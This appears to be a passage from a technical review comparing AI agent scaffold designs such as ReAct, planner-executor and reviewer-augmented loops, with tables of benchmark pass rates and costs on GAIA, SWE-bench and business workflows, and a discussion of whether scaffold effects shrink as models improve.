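Three of the ten intervals exclude zero. Haiku did much better with planner-actor-rater at both levels, and Gemini did better with the planner-executor at Level 2. These three differences are still the clearest without the 314 trials. Judging by the widths of the intervals, all three should also remain significant after Holm's correction for ten comparisons, though Gemini's only narrowly.

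This is good evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, and different tools can't explain the interaction. It does not show that either design beats ReAct. The comparison also includes the rater's format check, which may have kept some of Haiku's answers from being marked wrong. All five models now have successors, so these effect sizes may no longer apply.

### Cost per correct answer

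The next table gives Starace's cost per correct answer at Level 2, in dollars, including spending on failed trials.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With every model, the planner-executor cost 15% to 44% less per correct answer than planner-actor-rater. With Gemini, it was also the most accurate of the fifteen systems at this level. With Haiku, the lower cost per correct answer is misleading, because the planner-executor got only 58 trials right, while planner-actor-rater got 110. The 52 extra correct answers cost about $0.79 each.

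The comparison with ReAct is less reliable. Starace calculated costs from token logs, which don't always include the providers' charges for search. The two structured scaffolds relied on that search, so their reported costs may be too low. The error in Anthropic's service raised Claude's reported costs, because the trials it ended cost money and produced no answers. Without those trials, Sonnet's $1.20 falls to $0.97.

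### Turning planning on and off in one loop

Fan, Zhang and colleagues isolated planning more cleanly in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a scaffold with a fixed ReAct loop and varied its planning, tools and context management. With planning on, the model has a to-do list tool. The scaffold prompts it to write a plan before doing anything else on any non-trivial task, and shows it the current list before each later turn. With planning off, the scaffold omits the tool and these messages but is otherwise the same.

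This is a ReAct loop in which the model must write a plan and keep updating it. It isn't a planner-executor, because one agent plans and acts in the same context and can revise the plan at any time.

The researchers tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most of the study's 176 settings concern context management. Only eight have planning off, one for each model on each benchmark, so the planning result is based on eight matched pairs. The table shows the pass rate in percent and the mean cost per task, without and with planning.

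| Model | SWE-bench pass rate | SWE-bench cost | Terminal-Bench pass rate | Terminal-Bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0 → 68.6 | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | $3.71 → $2.22 |

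Fan and colleagues conclude that planning improves accuracy for weaker models and mainly saves money for stronger ones. The evidence for the accuracy claim comes from a single model, Nemotron-3 30B. It gained 11.6 points on SWE-bench, the only significant change in pass rate in the table. On Terminal-Bench, it gained four tasks.

Planning cut costs on SWE-bench by about 30% for the two strongest models. Without planning, Nemotron-3 550B cost $0.98 more per task and solved 2 percentage points more tasks, or about $49 per additional solved task. The 2-point gain may be noise, because each setting ran only once per task. With the variances from the earlier flip-rate example, a difference on 500 tasks would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so we can't rule out that planning slightly lowers or raises accuracy. The savings might also be smaller in practice, because the listed prices include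 no discount for cached input.

Records of where the trials stopped help explain both effects. A language model labelled each step, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators about 94% of the time. On SWE-bench, the median trial by Nemotron-3 30B lasted 5 turns without planning and 40 with it. The share of its trials that ended before it had edited any code was 69% without planning and 28% with it. Most of those in the group without planning ended while the model was still looking for the place to edit.

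Planning seems to have kept this model working without improving its edits. Of the trials in which the model edited the code, about 43% succeeded without planning and 35% with it. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the trials that reached an edit without planning may have been on easier tasks. A simple message telling the model to continue might therefore produce much of the gain, but the experiment did not test this.

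The stronger models, by contrast, rarely stopped before editing but kept checking their work long afterwards. Planning shortened the median SWE-bench trial from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by reducing these late checks. Nemotron-3 120B fits neither pattern. With planning, the share of its trials that ended without an edit rose from 16% to 24%.

### Eighteen designs for office work

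*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) compared 18 designs on two business workflows. The simpler one handles time-off requests with 8 tools, and the other routes customer requests with 31. Each workflow has 60 requests, and each system attempted every request eight times. To pass, an agent had to use the right tools with the right inputs and reach the right decision.

Each design uses a single agent or one of two kinds of team. The designs also vary in their memory settings, in whether they include "thinking tools" for writing out intermediate reasoning, and in which of two ways the model requests tools. As in the Corral study, the version called ReAct has the model write its tool requests as text and the other uses native tool calls, so the comparison doesn't test planning before acting.

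Native tool calls usually did better than written ones, but a single GPT-4.1-mini agent handling time-off requests scored 42% to 51% with written tool calls and 20% to 35% with native ones. Teams of agents using written tool calls did badly with every model. Claude Sonnet 4 invented tools, agents or inputs in 36% of those trials and in none of its other trials.

Whether a team helped depended on the task and the grading as well as the model. On time-off requests, o3-mini scored 56.7% alone and no more than about 6% in a team with native calls. On customer routing, it scored 22.3% in a team and at most 2% alone. With native calls, GPT-4.1 teams made the right final routing decision 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 79% to 86% for a single agent. But GPT-4.1's best overall score came from a single agent, because that score also required the right tools and inputs.

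Results on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold differ between the two workflows. On time-off requests, the scores of the two best models, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4, had standard deviations of 13 and 16 points across the 18 designs, while o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both had about 22. On customer routing, Sonnet 4 had the largest standard deviation, at 12 points, and three of the weaker models had standard deviations below 2 because they failed almost everything. Bogavelli and colleagues divide each standard deviation by the mean, which makes weak models look unstable simply because their scores are low.

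These results come from only two workflows and six models that are now old. The study also reports no costs, so it can't show whether any of the teams was worth its extra calls.

### Adding a reviewer to a ReAct loop

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the ReAct prompt the same and added two more model roles. A critic checks each action before it runs and can block it. A context manager rewrites a summary of the established facts after each action and must accept the answer before the trial can end. On the Moon question, a context manager that had recorded "minimum perigee" as a requirement could reject an answer based on the average distance.

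Three base models were run on 165 GAIA questions and 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three attempts each. The table gives average pass rates in percent and mean cost per trial.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | DeReAct | Change in points | ReAct cost | DeReAct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | 41.4 | +6.5 | $0.02 | $3.67 |
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 54.5 | +4.2 | $0.57 | $5.08 |
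| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | 62.6 | +1.0 | $1.70 | $4.85 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0 | 44.0 | +7.0 | $0.32 | $2.79 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 | +5.2 | $3.55 | $5.38 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9 | 65.6 | −0.3 | $3.94 | $3.94 |

DeReAct's gain shrinks as the model gets stronger, and a ceiling effect doesn't explain the decline. On SWE-bench, DeReAct multiplied Qwen's odds of success by 1.34, Sonnet's by 1.23 and Opus's by 0.99. A calculation from the published p-values shows that the drop from Qwen to Opus is clear on SWE-bench but could be due to chance on GAIA.

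The context manager also changed with the base model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the context manager for Qwen and Sonnet, while Opus was its own. Haiku was also the critic throughout. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from Haiku's help, but no run used Qwen as its own critic to test this. When Haiku managed the context for Opus, Opus's GAIA score fell by 3 to 5 points, depending on how much history was visible. The Opus results in the table come from the best of four configurations on GAIA and the best of five on SWE-bench, so Opus also had more tuning.

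Vohra and colleagues found no gain in accuracy for Opus even with that advantage, but its answers were better supported. Another model rated the answer as fully supported by the trial's evidence in 70% of Opus's GAIA trials with DeReAct and 61% with ReAct. Admitted guesses fell from 21% with ReAct to 15% with DeReAct. Accuracy doesn't measure this benefit, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

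The costs weaken the case for using DeReAct with weaker models. On GAIA, Sonnet with plain ReAct scored 9 points higher than Qwen with DeReAct and cost less than a sixth as much. Opus with plain ReAct beat Sonnet with DeReAct on both benchmarks and cost less. As with delegation, a fair test would also give plain ReAct the same budget for repeated attempts. The average costs include a few very long trials, because the limit was 1,000 steps, and they assume no caching. But Qwen's median cost per GAIA trial also rose, from about $0.01 with plain ReAct to $0.35 with DeReAct.

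### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

The gains from planning in Fan and colleagues' study and from review in DeReAct disappeared with stronger models. Starace found the largest effect with the strongest Claude model, but that result depends on the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools. When the tools were the same, scaffold choice changed Haiku's Level 2 score by 20 points, Sonnet's by 2 and Opus's by 4, so the weakest Claude model was the most sensitive to the scaffold. Gemini is the exception, because it is a strong model but still gained 11 points from the planner-executor.

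Weak models' tendency to stop too early may explain several of the results. Nemotron-3 30B often stopped before editing anything, and a to-do list kept it going. Haiku averaged 4.4 tool calls per Level 2 question in the planner-executor, where nothing reviews the answer, and 6.4 in planner-actor-rater, where a rater can make it continue. In DeReAct, the context manager rejected 93% of Qwen's final answers. On GAIA, adding the context manager alone produced 4.9 points of Qwen's 6.5-point gain.

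The explanation does not fully account for the SWE-bench results, where the context manager alone lowered Qwen's score by 3.5 points and the critic alone raised it by 6.6 points. Blocking faulty commands seems to have mattered more there than preventing an early finish.

It would also explain why planning helped one weak model and perhaps hurt another. Nemotron-3 30B could revise its list as it learned more. Haiku's planner had to write the whole plan without tools, and its executor then had to follow it. A strong model is more likely to write a good plan up front, which may be why Gemini did well with the same scaffold. This idea could be tested by giving one weak model both kinds of plan, with the same tools and stopping rule.

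The tasks also differ, because a coding agent can run tests to find out whether it has finished, while a GAIA agent usually has no such check. In DeReAct's plain ReAct trials, Opus tested its code properly in 78% of cases and Qwen in only 5%, so a reviewer had little to add to Opus's work. A model's need for a reviewer therefore depends on how reliably it tests its own work as well as on its ability.

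In the coding studies, the best models that Fan and colleagues and Vohra and colleagues tested solved between 65% and 70% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the best scores are now above 80%. Their results suggest that extra structure stops raising accuracy well before a model reaches the current frontier. That would fit Liu and Han's finding, from tests on newer models, that swapping the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one.

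The scaffold still matters when accuracy gains are smaller, since planning cut the cost of Fan and colleagues' two strongest models by almost a third on SWE-bench. These studies don't show what will happen on harder tasks. None of them compared planning with ReAct on GAIA's hardest questions, Level 3, using the same tools for both. Opus 4.7 had little room to improve on Level 1 questions and more on Level 2, and a new model may show the same pattern on tasks it often fails.
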